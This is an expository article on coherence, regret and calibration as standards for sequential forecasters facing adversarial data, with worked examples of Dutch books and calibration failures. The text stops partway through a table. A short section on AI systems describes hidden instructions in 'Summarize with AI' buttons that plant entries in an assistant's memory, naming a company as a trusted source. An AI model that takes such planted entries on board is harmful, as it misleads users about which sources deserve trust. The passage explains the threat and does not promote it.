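# Regret bounds and calibration as coherence norms for learners facing adversarial data

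## What are the rival norms, and what can the adversary do?

Sequential prediction is the problem of repeatedly forecasting or acting as data arrive one piece at a time. Weather services, spam filters and trading programs, for example, issue a prediction, then adjust to the outcome before making the next one. Statisticians, philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists study the problem and have proposed different standards for judging whether a system handles it well.

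The usual Bayesian standard is coherence, which requires that a learner's degrees of belief not commit it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Game theorists and computer scientists have mostly asked instead for guarantees about the learner's record on every possible sequence of data. Either its losses should stay close to those of the best fixed choice (low regret), or its stated probabilities should match the frequencies that follow (calibration). The choice of standard matters most when an adversary picks the data to make the learner fail.

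### The repeated game

A learner and an opponent play for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the learner forecasts the probability $p_t$ that the next outcome will be 1, and the opponent picks the outcome $y_t$, which is either 0 or 1. Both players then see both choices, and the learner updates before the next round. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) sets up the game this way, following a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

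In a second version, the learner chooses an action $a_t$ instead of a forecast, and a loss function $\ell(a_t, y_t)$ measures how bad that action is under the outcome $y_t$. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of an investor who puts one dollar into one stock each morning. By evening the investor knows how every stock performed, including the ones not bought.

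The learner's update rule is the function that takes the past data and returns the next forecast or action. It may use coin flips. For instance, a forecaster could announce either 30% or 60%, each with probability one half. The flips matter because they may be the only thing about the learner that a well-informed opponent does not know.

### Four kinds of opponent

The mildest opponent is nature, which draws every outcome independently from one fixed distribution, like a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6. Nothing the learner does affects the draws, and past frequencies are a good guide to future ones. Simple rules do well here, such as Follow the Leader, which always plays the action that has earned the most so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this rule is optimal under independent draws. But it earns nothing on a sequence that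 always rewards the action not in the lead.

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round, but it may still know a lot about the learner. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, construct one that simulates the entire game in advance. It cannot predict the learner's coin flips, so in each round it uses the learner's average forecast in place of the actual one.

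An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome knowing the learner's update rule and everything that has happened so far. If the rule is randomised, the adversary can compute the probability of each possible forecast but cannot see which one is drawn. Knowing the probabilities can be enough to harm the learner. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) consider an opponent of EXP3, an algorithm that keeps a probability for each action and draws its next action accordingly. The opponent copies EXP3's computations and sets each action's loss equal to its current probability, so the actions EXP3 is most likely to choose have the largest losses. EXP3's probabilities drift towards uniform, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

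The strongest adversary also sees the result of the learner's coin flip before it acts. If someone who controls the rain can read a forecaster's published chance of rain first, they can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast misses by at least one half. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call these forecasts "leaky". They also point out that a learner that doesn't randomize is always in this position, even if it publishes nothing, because an opponent who knows the rule and the history can compute the forecast. Against such a learner, all three adversaries are equally powerful if they know the rule, since even the oblivious one can simulate the whole game in advance and write down the worst sequence.

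### Why the question arises for AI systems

An opponent who knows exactly how a learner will respond to any data is mostly a theoretical idea when the learner is human, but much more realistic when the learner is software. A machine-learning system's update rule is a program that stays the same until a developer changes it, and developers often publish it. Anyone with a copy can run it on trial data to see how it responds. Even the learner's random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, so an opponent who obtains the seed can predict those too.

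Strangers can also write some of the data. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a system that uses its users' interactions to train its model Composer and produces a new version every five hours. Other systems keep their weights fixed but store notes from earlier conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the instructions are meant to add an entry to the memory of the user's AI assistant, such as one naming the company as a trusted source.

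Some of these cases match the theory only loosely. The person who plants a memory entry has probably never seen the assistant's code, and one user among thousands controls only a tiny part of a training run. Real opponents will often fall between nature and the adaptive adversary, but a developer seldom knows in advance where. That is a reason to be interested in guarantees that hold against the adaptive adversary.

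### Three norms

**No Dutch book.** A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. The buyer of a bet on a proposition $H$ pays $qS$ and receives the stake $S$ if $H$ is true, where $q$ is the betting quotient. The buyer's net gain is therefore $S - qS$ if $H$ is true and $-qS$ if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the standard argument that an agent whose credence in $H$ is $q$ should find either side of this bet acceptable, since its expected value given that credence is zero.

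Now take an agent with credence 0.3 that Alice will win an election, 0.4 that Bob will, and 0.6 that one or the other will. A bookmaker sells the agent a one-dollar bet on Alice and another on Bob, for 70 cents in total, and buys from the agent a one-dollar bet on "Alice or Bob" for 60 cents. If either candidate wins, the agent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If neither wins, no further money changes hands. The agent is ten cents down in every case. An agent satisfies the norm if no finite list of bets at its own quotients has this effect, that is, if no choice of propositions $H_i$ and stakes $S_i$ (negative for bets the agent sells) gives

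$$\sum_i S_i\,(\mathbf{1}_{H_i} - q_i) < 0 \quad \text{in every possible case,}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{H_i}$ equals 1 if $H_i$ is true and 0 otherwise. The bets in this example all take place at one time; the Lewis–Teller theorem extends the argument to the way credences change.

**Small external regret.** External regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single fixed choice that would have done best in hindsight:

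$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\ell(a_t, y_t) - \ell(a, y_t)\bigr].$$

The maximum is reached at the fixed choice $a$ with the lowest total loss. Both losses in each round use the outcome that actually occurred, even if $a$ would have provoked a different one. "Small" means small relative to $T$. A no-regret learner is one for which $R_T$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds on every data sequence, so that its average disadvantage per round shrinks to nothing. (A stricter relative, swap regret, allows a separate replacement for each action the learner used.)

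**Small calibration error.** A forecaster is calibrated if, among the days on which it gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30%, and likewise for every other figure it announced. Let $n(p)$ be the number of rounds with forecast $p$ and $m(p)$ the number of those rounds in which the outcome was 1. The calibration error is

$$C_T = \sum_{p} \left| m(p) - p \cdot n(p) \right|,$$

and again the aim is for it to grow more slowly than $T$. The Foster–Vohra theorem concerns this quantity, or the same quantity divided by $T$. It is a touchy measure. Ji and Gu give the case of a sequence with equally many 0s and 1s and a forecaster who says 1/2 every time. The error is zero. If the forecaster nudges each forecast by a different tiny amount, every round becomes a group of its own, each group misses by about one half, and the error leaps to about $T/2$.

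When the learner flips coins, regret and calibration error both depend partly on luck, and the guarantees usually concern their expected values.

### Ten rounds by hand

Suppose a learner forecasts 0.7 in the first round, then forecasts 0.7 whenever the last outcome was 1 and 0.3 whenever it was 0. Its loss in each round is the squared error, $(p_t - y_t)^2$. The example below applies this rule to a sequence of ten outcomes.

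| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The learner's losses add up to 2.90. Six of the ten outcomes were 1, so the best constant forecast in hindsight was 0.6. Its loss would have been 0.16 in each of those six rounds and 0.36 in each of the other four, for a total of 2.40. The learner's external regret is 2.90 − 2.40 = 0.50.

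To compute the calibration error, we group the rounds by forecast. The learner forecast 0.7 in seven rounds, where perfect calibration would require 4.9 ones. There were 4, a gap of 0.9. It forecast 0.3 in three rounds, where perfect calibration would require 0.9 ones. There were 2, a gap of 1.1. The calibration error is the sum of the gaps, 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.0.

An adversary who knows the rule can do far worse to this learner. It answers every 0.7 with a 0 and every 0.3 with a 1, producing the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The learner now loses 0.49 in every round, or 4.90 over ten rounds, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have lost 2.50. Regret rises to 2.40. All five forecasts of 0.7 precede a 0 and all five forecasts of 0.3 precede a 1, so the calibration error is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.0. Both regret and calibration error keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds if the adversary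 continues. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with a cruder score that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. That score detects no error here, because both averages are 0.5 over the ten rounds.

Regret and calibration error can also conflict. On the same alternating outcomes, a learner with the reverse habit forecasts 0.3 after a 1 and 0.7 after a 0, starting with 0.3. Its forecasts are on the correct side of 0.5 every time, so it loses only 0.90 in total. Its regret is −1.60, which means it beat every constant forecast. But a 1 occurred every time it forecast 0.7 and never when it forecast 0.3, so its calibration error is 3.0.

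To check the original learner for Dutch books, suppose that in each round its credence that the outcome will be 0 is one minus its forecast. A bet that pays a dollar on 1 and a bet that pays a dollar on 0 then cost a dollar together, so a bookmaker gains nothing by selling the learner both. The forecasts are also consistent across rounds, because they are the conditional probabilities of someone who believes from the start that the first outcome will be 1 with probability 0.7, and that each later outcome will repeat the one before it with probability 0.7. The learner is therefore following conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that the new credence in $A$ after learning $E$ is the old credence in $A$ given $E$.

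Whether the learner is coherent does not depend on the outcomes. It is just as coherent on the adversary's sequence, where its calibration error is 7.0, as on the sequence in the table, where it is 2.0. Someone who knew the alternating sequence beforehand could win money from the learner, but the same bets would have lost money on other sequences, so they are not a Dutch book. Dutch-book coherence concerns how a learner's commitments fit together, while regret and calibration concern how well it performs on the data that arrive, whoever chose them. A learner can therefore become incoherent without any change in its regret or calibration error. If it keeps the same forecasts for 1 but its credence in 0 is 0.1 higher in each round, a bookmaker can take ten cents from it every round, while both measures stay the same.

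## What does the Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating protect against?

The bets on Alice and Bob do not settle how an agent should change its credences when it learns something. Howson (1993) recounts in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* that Ian Hacking noticed this gap in 1967. An agent can hold coherent credences on Monday, see some evidence, and have entirely different ones on Tuesday. As long as Tuesday's credences are also coherent, nobody can make a Dutch book from Tuesday's prices.

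David Lewis closed the gap by supposing that the agent follows an update rule and that the bookie knows it. The bookie can then place some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards, planning the later ones around the credences the rule will produce. A Dutch book of this kind is called a Dutch strategy. According to the Lewis–Teller theorem, there is a Dutch strategy against any agent whose deterministic rule departs from conditionalization on some evidence the agent considered possible. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls writing the argument in 1972 as a course handout. He assumed it was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller published it in 1973, with Lewis's permission.

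### The bets, step by step

Suppose an agent will learn overnight whether the barometer has fallen. Let $E$ be the proposition that it has, and $A$ the proposition that it rains tomorrow. The agent's credence in $E$ is 0.5, and its credence in $A$ given $E$ is 0.6. If the agent learns $E$, conditionalization would set its credence in $A$ to 0.6, but the rule it actually follows sets that credence to 0.4.

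Today the bookie sells the agent two bets. The first is a conditional bet on rain that costs 60 cents. It pays a dollar if the barometer falls and it rains, pays nothing if the barometer falls and it stays dry, and is refunded if the barometer does not fall. The second is a side bet that costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the barometer falls. Both are fair by the agent's present credences.

If the barometer falls, the bookie returns and offers the agent 40 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if it rains. The agent's credence in rain is now 0.4, so it considers this price fair too. The agent's net gains, in dollars, are as follows.

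| | Barometer falls, rain | Barometer falls, no rain | Barometer does not fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Later sale | −0.60 | +0.40 | no bet |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The agent has bought a bet for 60 cents and sold the same bet back for 40, which costs it 20 cents if the barometer falls and nothing otherwise. The side bet evens this out to 10 cents in every case. Writing $P$ for the agent's present credences and $P_E$ for those the rule gives after $E$, the guaranteed loss is

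$$P(E)\,\bigl[P(A \mid E) - P_E(A)\bigr],$$

which here is 0.5 × 0.2. If the rule moves too high instead of too low, the bookie reverses all the bets. He can also raise the stakes as far as the agent will go.

This is the version in Howson's article. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) replaces the conditional bet with two ordinary ones, so the agent does not have to accept a special kind of bet. With these numbers, the agent pays 30 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the barometer falls and it rains, and another 30 cents for one that returns 60 cents if the barometer does not fall. An agent might not bother with bets that are merely fair, so Skyrms lets the bookie add a small premium to each one. If the premium is one cent on each of the three bets in the table, the agent strictly prefers to take each bet when it is offered, and the bookie still makes at least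 seven cents.

### Why a conditionalizer is safe

If the rule had moved to 0.6, the bookie would have had to buy the bet back at the price he sold it for. Only the side bet would have been left, and the agent might have won that.

In 1987 Skyrms generalised this by proving the converse theorem, which says that no Dutch strategy exists against an agent that has credences obeying the probability axioms and updates by conditionalization. The proof uses the fact that a bet on $A$ that the agent would accept tomorrow, after learning $E$, has the same payoffs as a bet on $A$ conditional on $E$ that it would accept today at the same price. The bookie's whole plan is therefore equivalent to a list of bets at today's prices. By the agent's present credences, these bets have a total expected value of zero, so the agent must at least break even in some possible case.

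Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that an agent that updates by conditionalization is immune to Dutch strategies even if its initial credences are "deviant or ill-advised". For example, an agent that starts out almost certain that falling barometers prevent rain is as safe from Dutch strategies as one that starts out with sensible credences about the weather.

### What the bookie has to know

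According to Rescorla, the bookie in this story must know in advance whether the rule will move the credence too high or too low, though he does not know whether the barometer will fall or whether it will rain. He must also learn the same evidence as the agent before he makes his second offer. If he learned more than the agent did, his profit would not be evidence of a fault in the agent.

Lewis also took for granted that what the agent learns is true, which is a strong assumption for a learner that reads sensors or web pages. Suppose the agent and the bookie both misread the barometer as having fallen. The agent gets its 60 cents back and loses 10 on the side bet, but it has also sold a bet on rain for 40 cents. If the day is dry, it finishes 30 cents ahead, so the book no longer guarantees a loss.

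Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) repairs this by changing the last bet. The bookie now offers to buy back the bet on rain whatever he and the agent come to believe about the barometer, but the sale is void if the barometer did not fall. An agent that is sure the barometer did not fall expects the sale to be void, so it has no reason to object. The agent then loses ten cents in every case, even when both are mistaken about the barometer. The argument therefore covers learners with bad data if the bookie has the same bad data.

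### Random rules and missing rules

The theorem applies to deterministic rules, which allow exactly one response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, shows how much depends on that. His example is a meteorologist waiting to hear where a hurricane has come ashore. Her credences are 60% for Panama City and 20% for Pensacola, both in Florida, and 15% for Mobile and 5% for Biloxi, which are not. If she learns only that it hit Florida, conditionalization requires her to move to 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. Her rule instead allows her to move to either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and it never allows 75%. (It gives her the same two options for Mobile and Biloxi if the hurricane missed Florida.)

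She violates conditionalization whether her credence moves to 70% or 80%, since conditionalizing would take it to 75%, but no Dutch strategy works against her. For 75 cents, a bookie can sell her a bet that the hurricane hits Panama City, conditional on its hitting Florida. If her credence drops to 70%, he buys the bet back and keeps five cents, but if it rises to 80%, he loses five cents by buying it back. Her initial credence of 60% is a weighted average of the credences she might end up with: 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 0% = 60%, where the last term covers the hurricane missing Florida. She behaves like someone who received an extra hint along with the news and conditionalized on both. If she always moved to 70% on learning that the hurricane hit Florida, her initial credence would not be this kind of average, and the bookie could exploit her.

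Pettigrew proves that any new set of credences can belong to a safe rule of this kind, as long as the agent becomes certain of what it has learned. Such an update alone therefore never shows that the agent's rule is open to a Dutch book. Whether a bookie can Dutch-book a forecaster that flips a coin every round is a separate question from the one Lewis answered.

An agent with no updating rule also escapes the Dutch book. If it waits for the evidence and then makes up its mind, the bookie doesn't know which way to bet. Suppose he sells the barometer bets expecting the agent to move to 0.4, but it moves to 0.8. If he then buys back the bet on rain, the agent ends up 30 cents ahead. Skyrms agrees that Lewis's proof does not show that anyone must have an updating rule.

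People can take this way out, but a programmed learner usually can't. Pettigrew distinguishes the plan an agent endorses from the dispositions it has, and the argument works for either. A program may have no plans in any interesting sense, but its code gives it dispositions, and a bookie with a copy of the code can work them out. A bookie who also has the random seed can predict the program's random choices, but if the learner's credences don't account for the seed, he is again winning with information the learner lacks.

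### Refusing the bets

Isaac Levi made the obvious reply for the agent in 1987, and Maher developed it in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992). The agent knows its own rule, so it can see that if it buys the first two bets, it will accept the third should the barometer fall, and will end up ten cents poorer either way. Refusing today's bets costs nothing, so an agent that looks ahead will refuse them. Maher compares the later bet to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely can still turn down an even-money bet on it if the government taxes winnings and allows no deduction for losses.

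Skyrms answers that the bookie can come back later. Suppose the agent refuses today's bets and the barometer falls. The bookie then offers 40 cents for a dollar bet on rain, and the agent, whose credence is now 0.4, sells. Judged by the agent's credences today, that sale loses 20 cents, because the bet is worth 60 cents if the barometer falls. The chance of the barometer falling is one half, so refusing today has an expected cost of ten cents, the same as accepting. With the one-cent premiums, accepting costs 7.5 cents on average and refusing costs 9.5, because the agent collects more premiums by accepting. An agent that foresees the whole scheme will therefore prefer to accept today's bets, even though they guarantee a loss.

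The bookie also has reason to follow through. If he starts with the same credences as the agent and updates by conditionalization, then after the barometer falls he values the bet on rain at 60 cents and will gladly buy it for 40. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* calls Skyrms's reply convincing. But under this reply, an agent that refuses today's bets is no longer certain to lose, and it gains 40 cents if the barometer falls and the day is dry. The charge against the agent becomes that its rule is a bad one by its own present estimate.

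The reply also works only if the agent cannot commit today to refusing tomorrow's offer. Many automated learners meet this condition because they must produce a forecast or a price in every round.

Howson, following David Christensen, raises a different objection, which accepts the arithmetic. He argues that holding one price fair today and another tomorrow is a change of mind, no more inconsistent than believing something today and disbelieving it tomorrow. Advertising both prices to a bookie would be foolish, but it would not make the agent's beliefs at either time incoherent.

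Maher gives a case in which it is rational to choose an update that violates conditionalization. You can bet on a coin toss, winning one dollar if you are right and losing two if you are wrong. A persuasive friend has a 90% chance of knowing how the coin will land. You know that if you talk to him, you will come away certain, when you ought to be only 90% sure. Talking to him is still worth 0.9 × \$1 − 0.1 × \$2 = \$0.70, while without his advice you would not bet and would make nothing. Skyrms agrees that an agent should weigh the drawbacks of incoherence against its benefits. The theorem shows a weakness that a bookie could exploit, and how much that matters depends on how likely the agent is to meet one and what the agent would have to give up to fix the weakness.

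### How little the norm asks of a forecaster

Conditionalization constrains an agent's later credences by tying them to its earlier ones. A learner that only forecasts the next outcome has announced very few earlier credences, so conditionalization places almost no constraint on its later ones.

To see this, take any deterministic rule for forecasting a sequence of 0s and 1s. Let $f(h)$ be the probability it gives to a 1 after the history $h$, and let $h_t$ be the history before round $t$. Multiply together the probabilities that the rule gave to each outcome as it arrived:

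$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f(h_t)^{\,y_t}\,\bigl(1-f(h_t)\bigr)^{1-y_t}.$$

This defines a probability distribution over whole sequences. After any history $h$, the next outcome is 1 with probability $f(h)$ and 0 with probability $1 - f(h)$. These add up to one, so extending every sequence by a round keeps the total probability at one. The conditional probability of a 1 after $h$ is the probability of $h$ followed by a 1, divided by the probability of $h$. The earlier factors cancel, leaving $f(h)$.

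The rule's forecasts are therefore the conditional probabilities of a single joint distribution, and the learner conditionalizes, with that distribution as its prior. The only exceptions are histories with probability zero, which arise when an outcome occurs that the learner had given no chance. The conditional probability is then undefined, so conditionalization doesn't determine a forecast.

For example, a learner might forecast a 1 with probability 0.5 in the first round, then 0.2 after a 1 and 0.9 after a 0. These forecasts imply probabilities of 0.10 for the sequence (1, 1), 0.40 for (1, 0), 0.45 for (0, 1), and 0.05 for (0, 0). Given a first outcome of 1, the probability of a second 1 is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, as Bayesian updating requires.

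The same construction works for a forecaster that always answers 0.9, even after a thousand 0s in a row. Its implied prior treats the rounds as independent, so the thousand 0s carry no information about the next outcome. The construction also works for a neural network that adjusts its weights by some arbitrary formula after every outcome, even if its programmer never thought about a prior. All deterministic next-outcome forecasters that avoid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 pass the test, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet an adversary can make any of them badly miscalibrated, as a sequence due to David Oakes shows.

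The norm starts to constrain the learner when it commits itself about more than the next outcome. Suppose that before the first round, the learner in the example also announces a credence that the second outcome will be 1. Its rule will give 0.2 if the first outcome is 1 and 0.9 if it is 0. It considers the two cases equally likely, so the only coherent credence is their average, 0.55. If it announces 0.7 instead, the bookie sells it a one-dollar bet on a second 1 for 70 cents, along with a bet that pays 70 cents if the first outcome is 1, for 35 cents. After the first round, he buys back the first bet at the learner's new price. If the first outcome was 1, the learner loses 50 cents on the resale and gains 35 on the other bet. If it was 0, the learner gains 20 cents on the resale and loses 35 on the other bet. Either way, it loses 15 cents overall.

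A weather service that forecasts Thursday's rain on Monday and again on Tuesday is in this position, and so is any learner that reports credences about a hypothesis as well as about the data. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove a general version for an agent that learns in stages and bets on an underlying fact at each stage. The agent avoids a sure loss exactly when its belief at each stage is a weighted average of the beliefs it might hold at the next. If the bookie can bet only on the underlying fact, any weights will do. In the example, a bookie who could bet only on the second outcome could not make a Dutch book against a credence of 0.7, because it lies between 0.2 and 0.9. He could make one against 0.95, since he could sell the bet at 95 cents and buy it back for at most 90.

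### Bayesian updating with the wrong likelihoods

An agent can update by Bayes' rule and still have incorrect likelihoods, which are the probabilities it gives the evidence under each hypothesis. Catonini and Lanzani show that such an agent is safe from a sure loss, as long as it never considers something possible after its evidence has ruled it out. It can still lose on average.

A learner considers two hypotheses equally likely and runs a test to tell them apart. It believes the test is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. Whichever hypothesis the test favours, the learner becomes 90% confident in it, so it will pay 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if that hypothesis is true. It gains 20 cents when the test is right and loses 80 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 20 cents (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 80 = −20), whichever hypothesis is true. The loss is not sure, because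 the test is sometimes right, but a bookie who can repeat the offer many times is almost certain to profit.

Their own example is about a man called Larry who wants to watch the New Year's fireworks, which are in the main square, at the marina or in the central park. Three buses, one to each place, are equally likely to come first, and he takes the first that comes. If the fireworks are not where he gets off, he assigns a 75% probability to the place where the previous bus was going. He will then accept a bet that wins him 9 if he is right and costs him 10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, Larry has one chance in three of finding them and making no bet, one of winning 9, and one of losing 10, so his average loss is one third. If three people who reason and bet like Larry each took a different bus, the group would lose 1 for certain.

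Catonini and Lanzani prove that an agent is safe from expected losses of this kind exactly when all its beliefs, including those it would have formed on the other buses, follow by Bayes' rule from a single prior with the correct likelihoods. (The prior may include fallback theories for evidence that the main one ruled out.) This requirement is much stronger than avoiding a sure loss, because besides having consistent beliefs, the agent has to be right about how the world produces its evidence. A bookie who exploits a learner's mistake about the test must know the test's true accuracy, so unlike Lewis's bookie, he knows something the learner does not.

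### An opponent who picks the data

Someone who chooses the data has an even greater advantage, because he knows what the evidence will be before the learner sees it. The conditionalizer from the ten-round example assigns probability 0.7 to each outcome repeating the last one. In each round, an opponent sells it a bet that pays one dollar if the more probable outcome occurs, charges 70 cents, and then produces the other outcome. After ten rounds the learner has lost seven dollars, although it had good reason to accept every bet given its own probabilities. Its prior gives this sequence of outcomes a probability of $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million.

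The converse theorem still holds here, but it doesn't protect the learner from an opponent who controls the evidence. It guarantees that for any plan of bets against a conditionalizer, there is at least one sequence of data on which the learner does not lose. Such an opponent can prevent that sequence from occurring, whereas a bookie who has to wait for the evidence cannot.

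## Can a forecaster stay calibrated on every possible data sequence?

Calibration, unlike coherence, depends on the data that arrive. In the early 1980s, statisticians began to ask whether coherence guarantees calibration and, if not, whether any forecaster can guarantee it.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who starts with a joint probability distribution over all future weather. Each evening she announces the conditional probability of rain the next day, and she later sees whether it rained. A critic tests her on a set of days that he selects. He decides whether to include each day the evening before, using anything known by then, including her forecast. Dawid proved that if the critic's set keeps growing, the difference between the fraction of rainy days in it and her average forecast for those days goes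 to zero, with probability one under her own distribution. If the critic keeps picking days on which she said about 30%, she is therefore certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run, which is what it means to be calibrated at 30%.

The proof looks at her daily surprises, $y_t - p_t$. Whatever has happened so far, she expects the next surprise to be zero on average, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid divides the first surprise in the critic's set by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds

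$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac1{2^2} + \tfrac1{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24},$$

so with probability one the sum settles at a finite value. It can only do so if the plain average of the surprises shrinks to zero.

The argument assumes only that the forecaster is coherent, which troubled Dawid. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Under her own distribution, the results are then independent flips of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds her figure on 80% of days for years, she must still give even odds for tomorrow and attribute the record to bad luck. Correcting her forecasts in light of the record would be incoherent, because they already take account of everything she knows, including the record.

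Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and Dawid thought no realistic forecaster would be sure of her own calibration. He also accepted a version of Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. A theory that makes her give probability zero to her own miscalibration breaks that rule, and he wrote that this made him less confident in coherence as a universal standard. He did not see this problem for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users would modify or discard it once its predictions went wrong.

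In a comment on the article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the lesson drawn from it. He pointed out that no human forecaster could write down the distribution the theorem assumes, because she would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory. He also asked what finite record should convince her that she is miscalibrated, since calibration is defined in the limit of an infinite sequence. His first objection is weaker for a programmed forecaster, whose update rule already implies such a distribution.

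According to Dawid, a distribution that somehow accounted for its own record and was calibrated on every sequence would remove the conflict. He thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that one existed.

### A bad sequence for every deterministic forecaster

Three years later, Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his example, nature computes the forecast and then makes it rain with a different probability. If the forecast $x$ is at most 1/2, the probability of rain is $x + 1/2$, and if the forecast is higher, the probability is $1 - x$. Rain therefore follows forecasts of 30% about 80% of the time, and forecasts of 70% about 30% of the time. Whatever forecast value the forecaster keeps using, the frequency of rain after it will be different.

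Dawid's reply in the same journal, "The impossibility of inductive inference", gave another proof. Later work credits him and Oakes with a simpler adversary that needs no randomness, the one that makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast then misses the outcome by at least 1/2. All the misses at any one forecast value go in the same direction, so none cancel and the calibration error is at least $T/2$. This works against every deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not.

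Laplace's rule is a good test case. It forecasts a 1 with probability

$$\frac{\text{ones so far} + 1}{\text{rounds so far} + 2},$$

which, as Dawid notes, is what a Bayesian announces who thinks the outcomes are flips of a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. Against the adversary, its first eight rounds go as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
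| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Miss | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The pattern continues forever. After 1,000 rounds, the rule has forecast exactly 1/2 500 times, each time followed by a 0, which adds 250 to the calibration error. The other 500 forecasts are all different, and each misses by slightly more than 1/2, which adds another 251.5. The total is therefore about 501.5, or roughly $T/2$, even though the rule's losses stay close to those of the best constant forecast.

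Pooling the 500 forecasts that each occur only once, instead of counting each as its own group, does not remove the miscalibration. These forecasts averaged about 0.497, but a 1 followed every time.

Dawid's theorem still holds for this forecaster. Its prior gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which the forecaster is miscalibrated in the long run, but the adversary chooses one of those sequences.

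### How common are the bad sequences?

Also in 1985, Mark Schervish proved that every forecasting system fails to stay calibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that on some sequences every computable forecaster fails. Dawid replied that this second set of sequences must still be sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns it probability zero.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, challenged this reply. He used a very lenient test, which sorts the days into those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with lower forecasts. A forecaster passes if the average miss shrinks to zero in each group. In his proof, two players take turns extending a sequence of 0s and 1s, adding as many digits as they like each time. The first player tries to make the forecaster pass the test, and the second tries to make it fail. On each of her turns, the second player copies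 the adversary above until the average miss in one of the groups is at least a quarter. She can do this however many digits the first player has added, so the two averages do not both shrink to zero.

Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and they treat meagre sets as negligible. The sequences on which a forecaster stays calibrated form a meagre set, so in this sense failure is typical. Belot concluded that Bayesians who require conditionalization ask people to be certain they will succeed at a task while knowing that they would fail in most of the possible cases.

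A set of sequences can be typical in Belot's sense and still have probability zero. If a forecaster always says 1/2, for example, the sequences on which calibration fails are typical, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability zero. His result therefore gives little reason to expect calibration to fail when forecasting ordinary weather. An adversary, however, needs only one such sequence, so the number of them hardly matters.

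### What a hidden coin flip buys

All these adversaries compute the forecast before choosing the outcome, which a forecaster can prevent by randomising. The Foster–Vohra theorem states that some randomised forecaster has an expected calibration error that grows more slowly than $T$ against every adaptive adversary. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". They had a technical report in 1991 but did not publish the paper until 1998.

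To see how the coin helps, suppose a forecaster uses only the ten forecasts 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. So far, the rounds where it forecast 0.45 have had 3 more ones than they should have, and the rounds where it forecast 0.55 have had 3 fewer. These two gaps contribute 6 to its calibration error. It now flips a fair coin to choose between these two forecasts for the next round. After that round, the contribution will be one of the following.

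| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says 0.45 | 5.55 | 6.55 |
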